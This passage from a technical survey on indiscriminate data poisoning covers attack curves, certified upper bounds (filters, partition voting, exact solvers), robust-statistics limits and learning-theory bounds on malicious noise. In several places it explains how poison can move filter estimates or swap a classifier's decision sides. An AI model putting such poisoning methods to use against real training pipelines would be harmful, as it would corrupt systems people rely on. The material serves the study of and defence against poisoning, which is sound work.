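The best attack with full knowledge of the system is at least as harmful as the best attack with partial knowledge, because a fully informed attacker can ignore part of what they know. We should therefore expect a perfect-knowledge curve to bound the curves of less informed attackers who use the same method. The bound is empirical because each curve comes from a search that may not find the best attack. A badly tuned search with full knowledge can do less damage than a lucky search without it, and a better method can also exceed the bound.

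In the main Enron experiments, the attacker knew the test set. When Koh and colleagues let the attacker see only the training data, the error from the influence attack dropped from 18.3% to 10.9%, and the error from the min-max attack from 23.7% to 19.0%. For each method, the better-informed attacker did more damage. But the min-max attacker who couldn't see the test set still did slightly more damage than the influence attacker who could, so 18.3% was not an upper limit for all attackers, even those who knew less.

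Similarly, an attack designed for the wrong learner settings can understate the error that poisoning can cause. Koh and colleagues designed attacks for a regularisation strength of 0.09, then used them on an L2-filtered learner with a strength of 0.009. The influence attack now caused less than 10% error, which makes weak regularisation look like a good defence, but the min-max attack, designed with the same wrong setting, still caused 22%.

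When the learner includes a filter, the definition of "perfect knowledge" should also cover whether the attacker knows about the filter. In the Curie experiment, the attacker knew the SVM and its training data, but the attack didn't use any knowledge of the filter. The result is therefore at best an empirical upper bound for attackers who are unaware of Curie.

### Computing a ceiling

A ceiling needs a different kind of argument, one that covers all permitted attacks without trying them. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave one for learners that first discard outliers and then train a linear classifier such as an SVM. (Learning theory also has limits that hold whatever the data distribution, but this ceiling is for a particular learner on a particular dataset.)

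The argument uses the trained model's test loss instead of its test error. Each step replaces the loss with a larger quantity, until the result no longer depends on the attacker's choice.

1. The average loss on clean test data is about the same as the average loss on the clean training data. This is an assumption. It is reasonable if the training set is large and the model is regularised enough not to memorise it.
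2. The total loss on the clean training data is no more than the total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, because a loss is never negative.
3. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss. So the trained model's total is no higher than the total that any other available model *v* would have on the same data.
4. Under *v*, no poisoned point that passes the filter can have a higher loss than the worst acceptable point.

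Dividing the totals by the number of clean points gives:

test loss ≤ (average clean loss of *v*) + *r* × (highest loss of any acceptable point under *v*)

Here *r* is again the ratio of poisoned to clean points. The right-hand side doesn't depend on which poison the attacker chose, so it bounds the loss under every attack that adds this much poison. For example, suppose *v* has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data and a loss of 0.2 on the worst acceptable point. With *r* = 10%, no attack can push the loss above 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.07. The SVM's hinge loss is at least 1 for every misclassified point, so an average loss of 0.07 means an error of at most 7%.

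The filter discards some clean points along with the poison, and Steinhardt and colleagues also assume that losing these clean points barely changes the model. Because of the two assumptions, they call their upper bounds approximate.

Any *v* gives a valid ceiling on the worst-case training loss, and their algorithm repeats two steps to find a *v* that gives a low one. It finds the acceptable point with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that point and on the clean data. The points it finds also form an attack, which gives a floor for the same worst-case loss. When the filter's limits are fixed, the floor and the ceiling come close together on large datasets.

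Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a defender whose filters use the true average of each class, which no real defender knows. They combined the L2 filter, which they call a sphere defence, with the slab filter. On MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, they added poison equal to 30% of the clean data (ε = 23%). None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset, and the ceilings were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. Because the ceilings were also low, the flat measured curve here did reflect a robust learner.

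The results were different on the text datasets, IMDB and Enron. On IMDB, their attack raised the error from 12% to 23% with poison equal to only 3% of the clean data, despite the ideal filter. On both datasets, the ceiling was also well above what the attack achieved. A text feature counts how often a word occurs, so it must be a whole number. The ceiling calculation ignores this restriction and allows impossible emails and reviews, while the attack has to find possible ones and may miss the most damaging. Both the ceiling and the attack therefore contribute to the gap.

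A real filter has to estimate the class averages from data that contain poison. Steinhardt and colleagues could still show that MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish were resilient when the poison was at most 5% of the clean data. At 30%, their attack moved the averages and so changed which points the slab filter accepted. The error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The 7% ceiling was correct for the ideal filter, but not for one that estimates the averages from poisoned data.

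This example also shows that a measured curve can lie far below the worst case. Koh and colleagues later ran their influence attack on MNIST-1-7 with the same 30% of added poison. It raised the error by 1.1 percentage points, or by 7.5 points when they updated the filter's limits during the attack. The specialised attack from 2017 had raised it by 39 points. Koh and colleagues weren't sure whether the influence attack did worse because of poor tuning or because of a weakness of gradient methods.

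Steinhardt and colleagues intended their ceilings for the design stage, since the calculation needs clean data that a deployed system may not have. They also depend on a convex loss, for which training reliably finds the minimum. A neural network's loss isn't convex, and poisoned points might steer its training into a bad local minimum that the argument doesn't cover.

### Training on separate parts and taking a vote

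Levine and Feizi (2021) avoided this problem by changing the learner. Their method splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions on every test input by vote. The models can be neural networks, because the proof doesn't require analyzing how they train.

For each poisoned point to affect at most one vote, two conditions must hold. First, a fixed rule must assign each training point to one part of the data without using the other points or anything the attacker can change in existing points, so that each poisoned point affects only one part. Second, training must be repeatable, so that a model whose part hasn't changed comes out the same and casts the same vote.

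Suppose the winning class has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*. The most damaging thing one poisoned point can do is to move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. After *p* poisoned points, the winner still has at least *a* − *p* votes and the runner-up has at most *b* + *p*. The prediction is safe as long as

*a* − *p* > *b* + *p*, or equivalently *p* < (*a* − *b*)/2.

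If ties go to the original winner, *p* can also equal (*a* − *b*)/2.

For example, 25 models vote on an image of a 1. Sixteen vote for "1", seven for "7" and two for "4", so "1" leads by nine votes. Four poisoned points cannot change the prediction, because at worst they leave "1" ahead by 12 votes to 11. Five could change the prediction to "7", by 12 votes to 11.

A poisoned point counts once for each part it changes, and that number depends on the attack. Injecting a point or flipping a label changes one part, provided that the rule assigning points to parts ignores labels. If the rule uses a point's features and the attacker alters them, the point may move from one part to another, which changes both parts and so counts twice.

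Repeating the calculation for every test input gives a *certified curve*, a proven upper limit on test error plotted against the number of poisoned points. At each *p*, the certified error counts the test inputs that the models get wrong without poison and those whose margin is too small to withstand *p* poisoned points. If 10 of 100 inputs are wrong from the start and another 25 have margins too small to withstand four poisoned points, the certified error at *p* = 4 is 35%, and no permitted attack with four points can push the test error higher. The true worst-case error may be lower, because the attacker has to use the same four points against all the inputs, while the calculation allows a different four for each.

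The vote margin can't exceed the number of models, so a prediction from 1,000 models can't be certified against more than 500 poisoned points. Using more models raises this limit but leaves each with less data. With 50,000 training images, each of 1,000 models is trained on only 50. The certificate applies only to the voting learner and doesn't limit the damage to a single network trained on all the data, which is what most developers use.

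### How close attacks and certificates now come

For very small learners, researchers can close the gap. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, wrote the poison, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. The solver tracks the most damaging attack found so far and a proven limit on the damage any attack can do. When that attack's damage equals the limit, it gives an exact point on the worst-case curve.

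In their label-flipping experiment, Sosnin and colleagues trained a linear model with nine features on 100 synthetic points and tested it on 40. Within an hour, the solver could prove the worst case for up to five flipped labels (ε = 5%). For six or more flips, it still produced a valid upper bound on the worst case, but the best attack it found did not reach that bound. The results apply to one random starting point and one order of the training data, so another run of the same learner could have a different worst case.

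*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that computing the exact robustness of a single prediction is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. No efficient method is known, so exact computation will probably be difficult for larger problems. The paper instead computes lower and upper bounds on robustness.

Other methods give up exactness to handle larger models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) tracks the range of values each parameter could take under any permitted poison, from one training step to the next. The final ranges cover every model the attacker could produce. But each step overestimates the ranges somewhat, and they can become too wide to be useful. On the small datasets that Sosnin and colleagues used, existing methods of this kind could give only the trivial guarantee that accuracy is at least 0%.

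The voting certificate can also underestimate how much poisoning a prediction survives, because it assumes that one poisoned point is always enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels must be flipped to change each model's vote to each other class, then finds the combination of vote changes that reverses the overall result with the fewest flips. In the example with 25 models, the attacker had to change five votes. If each change takes at least three flips, reversing the result takes at least 15, so the prediction survives 14 flips instead of four.

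To count the flips exactly, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use very wide neural networks, which behave like simpler models as their width grows without limit. With two classes and strong enough regularisation, such a network's prediction is a weighted vote of the training labels, where each weight depends on how similar the training example is to the test input. The best attack therefore flips the labels that contribute most to the current prediction. If the contributions are 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, they add up to 7. Flipping the largest lowers the total to 1, and also flipping one of the 2s lowers it to −3, so changing the prediction takes two flips.

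On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, the method used ten wide networks to certify half of the correctly classified test images against at least 219 flipped labels, or 0.44% of the training set. With 1,000 networks, the number fell to 173. On the ten MNIST digits, it fell from 356 flips (0.59%) with 12 networks to 82 with 1,200. A strongly regularised model trained on a large part of the data can be so hard to change that splitting the data further weakens the guarantee.

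Mohgaonkar and colleagues' single model, trained on all of CIFAR-10, kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi's evaluation couldn't certify any test image beyond 500 flips. But Mohgaonkar and colleagues' calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it assumes that the attacker changes only labels, not images. The heavy regularisation can also reduce clean accuracy.

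The width of the gap depends heavily on the learner and the attack. It is zero for a linear model with 100 training points and five flipped labels, and a few percentage points of error for an SVM on MNIST-1-7 with an ideal filter, even with a lot of poison. On text data with the same kind of filter, the gap is already wide at a few percent poison. For full-size neural networks trained in the usual way, there doesn't seem to be a published pair of curves, one from a strong attack and one certified, from which to measure the gap. The certificates for CIFAR-10 can't provide the second curve because they don't bound the error an attacker could cause by adding crafted images.

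## The worst possible curve in theory

For most learners, nobody can compute the exact worst-case curve. Robust statistics measures how far a given share of bad data can push an estimate, and for very simple learners that is enough to write the whole curve as a formula. Learning theory gives a minimum error that an attacker can force on any learner, but only for some kinds of data.

### How far bad data can push an estimate

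Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are wrong. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) credits Peter Huber's work of 1964 and Frank Hampel's of 1968 with founding the field. Huber modelled bad data as a mixture:

(1 − ε)*F* + ε*H*

A fraction 1 − ε of the data follows the clean distribution *F*, and the rest follows an arbitrary distribution *H*. When an attacker injects points, ε is the poisoning fraction and the attacker chooses *H*.

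Suppose we estimate the centre of *F* by the mean or the median (the middle value after sorting). Statisticians use three quantities to describe how bad data shift such an estimate *T*.

The *influence function* gives the effect of a tiny amount of contamination at a single value *x*. *The Derivative of Influence Function, Location Breakdown Point, Group Leverage and Regression* (2016) defines it as:

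IF(*x*) = the limit of [*T*((1 − ε)*F* + εΔₓ) − *T*(*F*)]/ε as ε shrinks to 0

Here Δₓ is a distribution with all its weight on *x*. The influence function is the slope, at ε = 0, of the estimate plotted against ε when the attacker puts every poisoned point at *x*. For the mean, it equals *x* minus the clean mean, so it grows without limit as *x* moves away. For the median of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, it is about 1.25 when *x* is above the median and about −1.25 when *x* is below. Distance doesn't matter because a point far below the median shifts the ranking no more than a point just below it.

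The *maximum-bias curve* shows, for each ε, the largest shift in an estimate that any contamination *H* could cause. The mean's maximum bias is infinite for any ε above zero. For the median of the same bell curve, it is Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This gives 0.14 at ε = 10%, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%. As *Topological Learning under Sparsity through Huberized Distance Functionals* (2026) points out, maximum bias captures only the effect of contamination, so it leaves out the error that a real experiment also has from drawing a finite sample.

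*A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) defines the *breakdown point* as the smallest ε at which the maximum bias becomes infinite. It is 0 for the mean and ½ for the median. If shifting all the data shifts an estimate of the centre by the same amount, the estimate's breakdown point cannot exceed ½. At ε = ½, the attacker can add a copy of the clean data a million units away, and nothing in the combined data shows which half is genuine.

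### Two rules for placing a threshold

A small example shows which of these properties a classifier built on means or medians inherits. Each data point is a single number *x*. The two classes are equally common and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with the negative class centred on −1 and the positive class on +1. Two learners each choose a threshold and label everything above it positive. The mean rule puts the threshold midway between the two class means, and the median rule puts it midway between the class medians. With plenty of clean data, both choose 0. This is the best possible threshold, but it still misclassifies 15.9% of test points because the classes overlap.

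The attacker adds points at *x* = −5 with the label "positive" until they make up a share *s* of the positive class. If the attacker may add only positive-labelled points between −5 and 5, no other placement does more damage to either rule. The results below are therefore exact worst-case curves for this attacker, provided the training set is large enough that random variation is negligible.

Under the mean rule, the mean of the poisoned positive class is (1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × (−5) = 1 − 6*s*. The negative mean stays at −1, so the threshold is −3*s*.

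The poisoned median *m* has half the positive class below it. All the poison lies below it, along with a share Φ(*m* − 1) of the clean positives:

*s* + (1 − *s*)Φ(*m* − 1) = ½

Solving this gives *m* = 1 − Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − *s*))). The point midway between *m* and −1 is the median rule's threshold:

−½Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − *s*))), for *s* below ½

With the threshold at *t*, the errors are the negatives above *t* and the positives below it. Each class makes up half of the test data, so:

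test error = ½[1 − Φ(*t* + 1)] + ½Φ(*t* − 1)

We still need to convert *s*, the poisoned share of the positive class, to ε, the poisoned share of the whole training set. With *n* clean points, *n*/2 of them positive, the attacker needs *p* = (*n*/2) × *s*/(1 − *s*) poisoned points to reach a share *s*. Substituting this into ε = *p*/(*n* + *p*) gives ε = *s*/(2 − *s*).

| *s* | ε | Mean rule: threshold | Mean rule: test error | Median rule: threshold | Median rule: test error |
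|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 15.9% | 0 | 15.9% |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | −0.30 | 16.9% | −0.07 | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | 11.1% | −0.60 | 20.0% | −0.16 | 16.2% |
| 0.4 | 25.0% | −1.20 | 29.7% | −0.48 | 18.6% |
| 0.49 | 32.5% | −1.47 | 34.4% | −1.03 | 26.7% |
| 0.51 | 34.2% | −1.53 | 35.4% | −3.00 | 48.9% |

Up to *s* = 0.49, the median rule has a lower error than the mean rule in every poisoned row, and the gap would be wider if the attacker could place points further out. With the poison points at −50, a share of *s* = 0.1 moves the mean rule's threshold to −2.55 and raises its error to 47.0%, while the median rule's error stays at 15.9%. With no limit on placement, any amount of poison can push the mean rule's error as close to 50% as the attacker likes, because the classifier ends up labeling almost everything positive.

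These learners also always label the upper side positive, which limits the damage from poisoning. Beyond *s* = ⅓, the poisoned positive mean is lower than the negative mean. A learner that assigned each input to the class with the nearer mean would then swap the labels of the two sides, and at *s* = 0.4 it would get about 70% of test points wrong.

### Why both curves start flat

At *s* = 0.1, the mean rule's test error has risen by only one percentage point, even though its breakdown point is zero. The rise is small because the clean threshold minimizes test error, and a smooth curve is level at its minimum, so a small shift in either direction barely raises the error. For a small threshold *t*, the error is about 15.9 + 12.1*t*² percent. The mean rule's threshold is −3*s*, so its error rises by about 109*s*² percentage points. For small *s*, the median rule's threshold is roughly −0.63*s*,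 and its error rises by about 4.7*s*² points.

Both slopes are therefore zero at *s* = 0, even though the mean rule's error grows 23 times as fast as *s* increases. At *s* = 0.01, the mean rule's error has risen by about 0.01 percentage points. On 10,000 test points, the standard error of an error rate near 16% is about 0.37 points, so a tester would see no difference between the rules. The difference would be clear in a plot of the threshold.

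A curve that starts flat may therefore only show that the learner's threshold was near its optimum before the attack. If the threshold starts too far from the optimum, poisoning can even reduce the error at first. Suppose a fault in the mean rule set its clean threshold 0.3 too high, giving an error of 16.9%. The attack would lower the threshold to 0 at *s* = 0.1, and the error would fall to 15.9% before it began to rise.

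The slope at zero can also mislead because it is a poor guide to the effect of larger amounts of poison. For the mean rule, the influence function predicts the threshold exactly, since a mean moves in proportion to *s*. For the median rule, the prediction of −0.63*s* is good at *s* = 0.1 but gives −0.25 at *s* = 0.4, about half the true shift. The 2016 paper on the influence function repeats Rousseeuw and Leroy's analogy of a stone attached to a beam, which bends in proportion to the stone's weight only up to some weight. This matters for machine learning because, according to *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026), several recent methods in effect use influence functions to approximate the maximum-bias curve.

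### Where the median rule collapses

Once *s* exceeds ½, the poison outnumbers the clean positives, so the median of the positive class jumps to −5 and the threshold to −3. The median rule's error rises from 26.7% at *s* = 0.49 to 48.9% at *s* = 0.51. The mean rule's error barely changes over the same range, from 34.4% to 35.4%. Its threshold of −3*s* stays above −3 until the positive class is all poison, so the median rule has the higher error for every *s* between ½ and 1.

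The median's breakdown point of ½ applies within one class, so the median can fail well before half of the whole training set is poisoned. With equal classes, the attacker reaches the breakdown point when a third of the training set is poisoned, and with unequal classes it can take much less. If positives make up 10% of the clean data, the attacker needs only as many poisoned points as there are clean positives, which is an ε of 9.1%.

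The breakdown point is also difficult to apply to test error, which cannot become infinite. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) addresses the same problem for correlations, which lie between −1 and 1. It loosely describes the breakdown value as the smallest ε that can make a result useless, and counts a correlation estimate as useless when perfectly correlated data can yield a negative correlation. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) instead defines a δ-breakdown point, the smallest ε at which contamination can shift the estimate by at least δ.

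For a classifier, the analyst has to choose what level of error counts as broken, and that choice can change which learner looks better. To reach 20% error, the attacker needs ε = 11% against the mean rule and 28% against the median rule. To reach 40% error, they need 44% against the mean rule but only 33% against the median rule.

### A limit that applies to every learner

The limits so far apply to particular estimates. In 1993, Kearns and Li proved a limit in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that applies to every learner, however much data and computing power it has. They used a model of bad data called malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. Each training example is clean with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, an adversary who knows the right answers and the learner's internal state replaces it with any example and label. In a large training set, the poisoned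 fraction is about η, so η corresponds to ε.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of the proof, which spam filtering illustrates well. A *concept* here is a complete rule for what counts as spam. Suppose two concepts agree about every message except one newsletter, which is spam under one and legitimate under the other. Many identical copies of the newsletter arrive, making up one ninth of all mail.

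In a training set of 1,000 emails with η = 10%, 900 emails are clean, and about 100 of those are the newsletter with its correct label. The attacker makes the other 100 emails copies of the newsletter with the wrong label. Whichever concept is true, the training set contains 100 newsletters marked as spam, 100 marked as legitimate and 800 other emails, so the learner cannot distinguish the two situations. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. A deterministic model, which always gives the same answer for the same input, must give every copy of the newsletter the same label. In one of the two situations that label is wrong, and the model's test error is 11.1%.

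In general, let the newsletter's share of clean mail be β. The labels balance when the poison matches the clean copies:

(1 − η)β = η, so β = η/(1 − η)

At noise rate η, no learner that outputs a deterministic model can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). Kearns and Li stated this limit in terms of the noise rate, which must be below *e*/(1 + *e*) to guarantee an error below *e*. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy therefore requires less than about 10% bad data. An attacker who controls more examples than the attack needs can make the rest honest.

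Since η corresponds to ε, the limit η/(1 − η) equals the ratio *r*. With 10 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, the limit is an error of 10%.

The adversary's choices are what make this noise so harmful. Diochnos contrasts it with random classification noise, which flips every label with the same probability η and leaves the inputs alone. A concept whose true error is *R* then disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

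η + (1 − 2η)*R*

When 20% of labels are flipped at random (η = 20%), a perfect concept disagrees with 20% of the labels and a concept with 10% error disagrees with 26%. The perfect concept still disagrees least for any η below ½, so a learner with enough data can bring its test error arbitrarily close to zero. Diochnos's bound on the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 25 at η = 40%. Because more data can overcome random label flips, they give only a loose lower bound on the worst case, though this is just one of the reasons.

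### Reaching the limit

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) reaches η/(1 − η), at least if some concept available to the learner fits the clean data perfectly. ERM picks the concept that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set, poison included. The reasoning is the same as for Steinhardt and colleagues' ceiling, with mistakes counted in place of loss. The true concept makes at most *p* mistakes, all on poison, so the chosen concept also makes at most *p* mistakes. Its error on the clean points is therefore at most *p*/*n* = *r*, and with enough data its test error is about the same.

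In 1993, Kearns and Li proved that minimising disagreements with the training data achieves an error below *e* if the noise rate is under *e*/4. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) describes the tight bound as well known: at noise rate η, empirical risk minimisation achieves an error of about η/(1 − η), and no deterministic model can guarantee less.

A guarantee here must hold for every possible distribution of inputs, so one bad distribution is enough to break it. Diochnos calls the two-input distribution in the proof "pathological". On other data, the attacker may do much less damage. If the only two candidate concepts disagreed about half of all mail, an attacker with η = 10% could never balance the labels. Correct labels for the disputed messages would make up 45% of the training set and wrong ones at most 10%, so the learner could follow the majority and make no errors.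 Similarly, the 7% ceiling for handwritten 1s and 7s with an ideal filter at *r* = 30% doesn't contradict the limit of 30%, because that learner only had to withstand poison in one dataset.

A learner that is optimal across all distributions can also be a poor choice for a particular one. A third learner in the two-class example chooses the threshold with the fewest training mistakes. With *s* = 0.1, there are 5.6 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, and the attacker's best plan against this learner is to place them near −0.7. Lowering the threshold from 0 to just below −0.7 adds 5.5 mistakes per 100 clean points but removes 5.6 on the poisoned ones, so the learner lowers it. Its test error becomes 21.3%, compared with 16.9% for the mean rule and 15.9% for the median rule.

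This learner's worst-case curve doesn't start flat, although its clean threshold is also 0. The error can rise by almost *r* from the beginning, because a little poison in the right place moves the threshold a long way. The curve starts flat only if the threshold starts in the best place and also responds smoothly to poison. If a tester had attacked this learner only with points at −5, it would have looked perfectly robust until ε passed 25%, because its threshold would have stayed at 0. Its error would then have jumped to 50%.

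### Models that answer at random

The proof of the limit relies on the model giving every copy of the newsletter the same label. A randomised model can instead flip a coin to label each copy. It is then wrong about half the copies whichever concept is true, so its expected error is ½ × η/(1 − η). No learner can do better in this example, because any other probability would raise the error under one of the two concepts.

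Until recently, nobody knew whether a learner could achieve this for every class of concepts with a reasonable amount of data. Blanc reports that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues achieved it in 1999 with a training set larger than the number of possible inputs, but reached only 6/7 of the deterministic limit with realistic amounts of data. Blanc's learner gets within any chosen margin γ of the optimum using a number of examples proportional to *d*/γ², where *d* measures how varied the concepts are.

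The learner keeps a weighted mixture of concepts, which it turns into a probability for each label. In each round, it looks for the concept that, if true, would make its current predictions look worst, then shifts the mixture a little towards that concept. It stops when no concept would make the predictions look bad.

Randomised models have less of an advantage over deterministic ones when no single input is very common. Suppose the disputed ninth of the mail consisted of thousands of different messages. A deterministic model could fix each message's label in advance with one coin flip, and would be wrong about roughly half of them under either concept. Blanc proves that without very common ("heavy") inputs, a deterministic model can replace a randomised one with about the same error.

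An attacker who alters existing points can do more damage than one who adds the same share. Theorists call this nasty noise when the attacker sees the whole clean dataset first and picks which points to change. If the newsletter makes up 20% of the mail, the attacker can relabel half the copies with η = 10%, and the labels balance. The deterministic limit is therefore 2η. Blanc gives the best achievable errors for randomised models too:

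| What the attacker can do | Deterministic model | Randomised model | At η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply any examples in randomly chosen places | η/(1 − η) | ½ × η/(1 − η) | 11.1% and 5.6% |
| Replace examples of their choice | 2η | 1.5η | 20% and 15% |
| Flip labels of their choice | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |

A randomised learner that knows how clean inputs are distributed can bring the 1.5η down to η.

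### The cost of computing a robust model

These are limits on what any learner could achieve with the data, and a practical learner may do much worse. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, note that a brute-force search through all the concepts achieves an error proportional to η, but usually takes far too long. For example, a conjunction is a rule such as "contains *free* and *prize* but not *invoice*". With 30 words, each of which the rule can require, forbid or ignore, there are about 200 trillion conjunctions to try.

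For some classes of concepts, a fast algorithm can tolerate the highest possible noise rate. Kearns and Li gave one for symmetric functions, which depend only on how many features are present. The learner takes a majority vote among the training examples with no features, another among those with one, and so on. For conjunctions, Kearns and Li found evidence that fast algorithms tolerate less noise. Approaching the limit with a fast algorithm that outputs a conjunction is at least as hard as improving on the best approximation they knew for set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

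Blanc's learner also has this difficulty. It is fast only if it has an ERM oracle, a subroutine that finds the concept with the fewest mistakes, and for many classes no fast one is known. Training a neural network by small parameter updates isn't a substitute, because it isn't guaranteed to find the fewest mistakes.

Kearns and Li also found a general method that makes any fast learner tolerate a little noise. If the original learner needs *m* clean examples, the new one withstands a noise rate on the order of (log *m*)/*m*. For *m* = 1,000, that is below 1%, ignoring constant factors.

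The comparison between adding and altering points also changes when learners must be fast. Blanc and colleagues proved that if a fast learner withstands malicious noise on every distribution with error *e*, then another fast learner withstands nasty noise at the same rate with error of about *e*(1 − η) + η. Letting the attacker choose the points therefore adds at most about η to the error. The result fails for learners designed for one known distribution of inputs. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, a fast learner can learn some classes accurately when, say, 1 example in 100 is malicious, but no fast learner exceeds 51% accuracy on those classes when an attacker chooses and alters a far smaller share of the examples. The gap between the two rates can be as large as one likes.

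## Reading the shape of a measured curve

Most features of a measured curve have more than one possible cause, because its shape depends on the learner, the attack and the tester's choices. A flat stretch, for example, may mean that the learner resists poisoning, but it can also result from a weak search for poisoning points or a tight limit on feature values.

### The value at zero

Testers measure every later rise from the error at ε = 0, so they should obtain that error in the same way as the rest of the curve. For example, *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests a network-intrusion detector that is a quantum classifier, a model designed to run on a quantum computer. Over five random initialisations, its mean error without poison was 14.5%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, while the model that did best on validation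 data had an error of 7.8%. If a tester started the curve at 7.8% and used the mean over initialisations for every later point, the curve would rise by nearly seven points even if the poison had no effect.

A low test error without poisoning doesn't mean the rest of the curve will stay low. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, attacked linear SVMs with no filter, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data (ε = 2.9%). On Adult, a census dataset, the error started at 21.5% and rose by only 3.2 percentage points. On a version of the Enron spam data without the 3% of emails closest to the SVM's boundary, the error started at 0.2% and rose by 33.1 points.

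### The early slope

The early slope is how many percentage points the error rises for each percentage point of poison. If the error rises from 4% to 10% as ε goes from 0 to 2%, the slope is 3. Suya and colleagues call an attack effective if the rise in error exceeds the poisoning ratio, which corresponds to a slope above about 1.

The slope depends heavily on how hard the tester searched for effective poisoning points. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) plots curves for the linear SVM and MNIST digit pairs used in the 2012 single-image attack, again with 100 training images and a perfect-knowledge attacker. The average error rose steadily, reaching 15–20% when the attacker controlled at least 4–6% of the training set. If the curves started at 2–5% error, as the single-image runs did, the slope was about 3.

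In those single-image runs, one crafted image raised the error to 15–20%, a slope of roughly 14. Biggio and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of attempts. They ran the single-image search from five starting points and kept the best result, but built the curves without restarts. The steady rise is therefore partly due to the less thorough search, and the worst-case curve for some of those draws must start far more steeply.

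The slope also depends on the interval. Suya and colleagues measured the error of poisoned models on Dogfish, the photographs of dogs and fish, at closely spaced amounts of poison. These are some of their results for the best attack they had:

| Poisoned points per 100 clean ones (*r*, in %) | Error on test images | Error on clean training images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.8% |
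| 0.5 | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 21.0% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 27.3% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 31.8% | 6.5% |

On the test images, the slope is 87 over the first 0.1%, but a tester whose first measurement after zero was at 3% would report a slope of about 11. Both figures probably exaggerate the harm to new images. The attacker had access to the test set, and the error on clean training images stayed far lower. Suya and colleagues concluded that the attack had overfitted to the test images because the dataset is small and has many features.

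A slope near zero is no more reliable, since even a fragile learner's curve can start flat if its threshold starts at the optimum.

### A sudden bend

Some bends in a measured curve are real, such as the jump in the median rule's error when the poison outnumbered the clean points of one class. Suya and colleagues derived an exact worst-case curve that can have an even larger jump. Their learner minimises the SVM's hinge loss on a single number *x*, choosing only the threshold and which side of it to label positive.

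Take the two classes from the previous section, centred on −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and let the attacker place poison with either label anywhere between −5 and 5. With a little poison, the attacker can only shift the threshold, and the error creeps up from 15.9% to 21.8%. With enough poison, they can make the learner swap the two sides. To do this, they put half the poison at −5 with a positive label and half at 5 with a negative one. Each poisoned point then has a loss of 6 if the sides are the right way round and no loss if they are reversed. On the clean data, the average loss is 0.40 the right way round and 2.01 reversed. The learner therefore swaps the sides when

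0.40 + 6*r* > 2.01,

which first happens at *r* = 27% (ε = 21%). The error jumps to 84.1%.

A coarse grid can make a steep climb look like such a jump. In the quantum-classifier experiment, the attacker relabelled examples of network attacks as harmless. Flipping 5% or 10% of the attack labels had no measurable effect on detection, but at 15% the model missed 38.7% of the attacks. These percentages count attack labels only. If the training pool is the 1,600 samples used for the clean model, ε was 3.5%, 7.1% and 10.6%. The experiment took no measurements between 10% and 15%, so the detection rate may have dropped suddenly at one point or fallen throughout the interval. A search that gets stuck at small fractions and succeeds at larger ones would also produce a bend.

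### Models that need a minimum amount of poison

An attacker can choose a bad model in advance and craft poison that makes training produce it, as in the KKT attack. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) showed in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* that for some target models, no choice of poison works below a certain poisoning ratio.

Training can end at the target parameters *w* only if the average gradient of the loss is zero there. The clean data usually pull the learner away from *w*, so the poison must supply an equal and opposite pull. For two-class logistic regression, Lu and colleagues looked at the pull along the direction of *w* itself. Only points that the target model classifies correctly pull in the direction the attacker needs, and their pull fades as the model becomes more confident about them. As a result, no poisoned point can contribute more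 than about 0.278. With *g* as the clean data's average gradient at *w*, this gives the condition:

*r* ≥ τ, where τ = (*w* · *g*)/0.278

Below the threshold τ, no poison can make training end at *w*, but above it some poison can, as long as the features are unrestricted. If *w* · *g* is negative, τ is zero.

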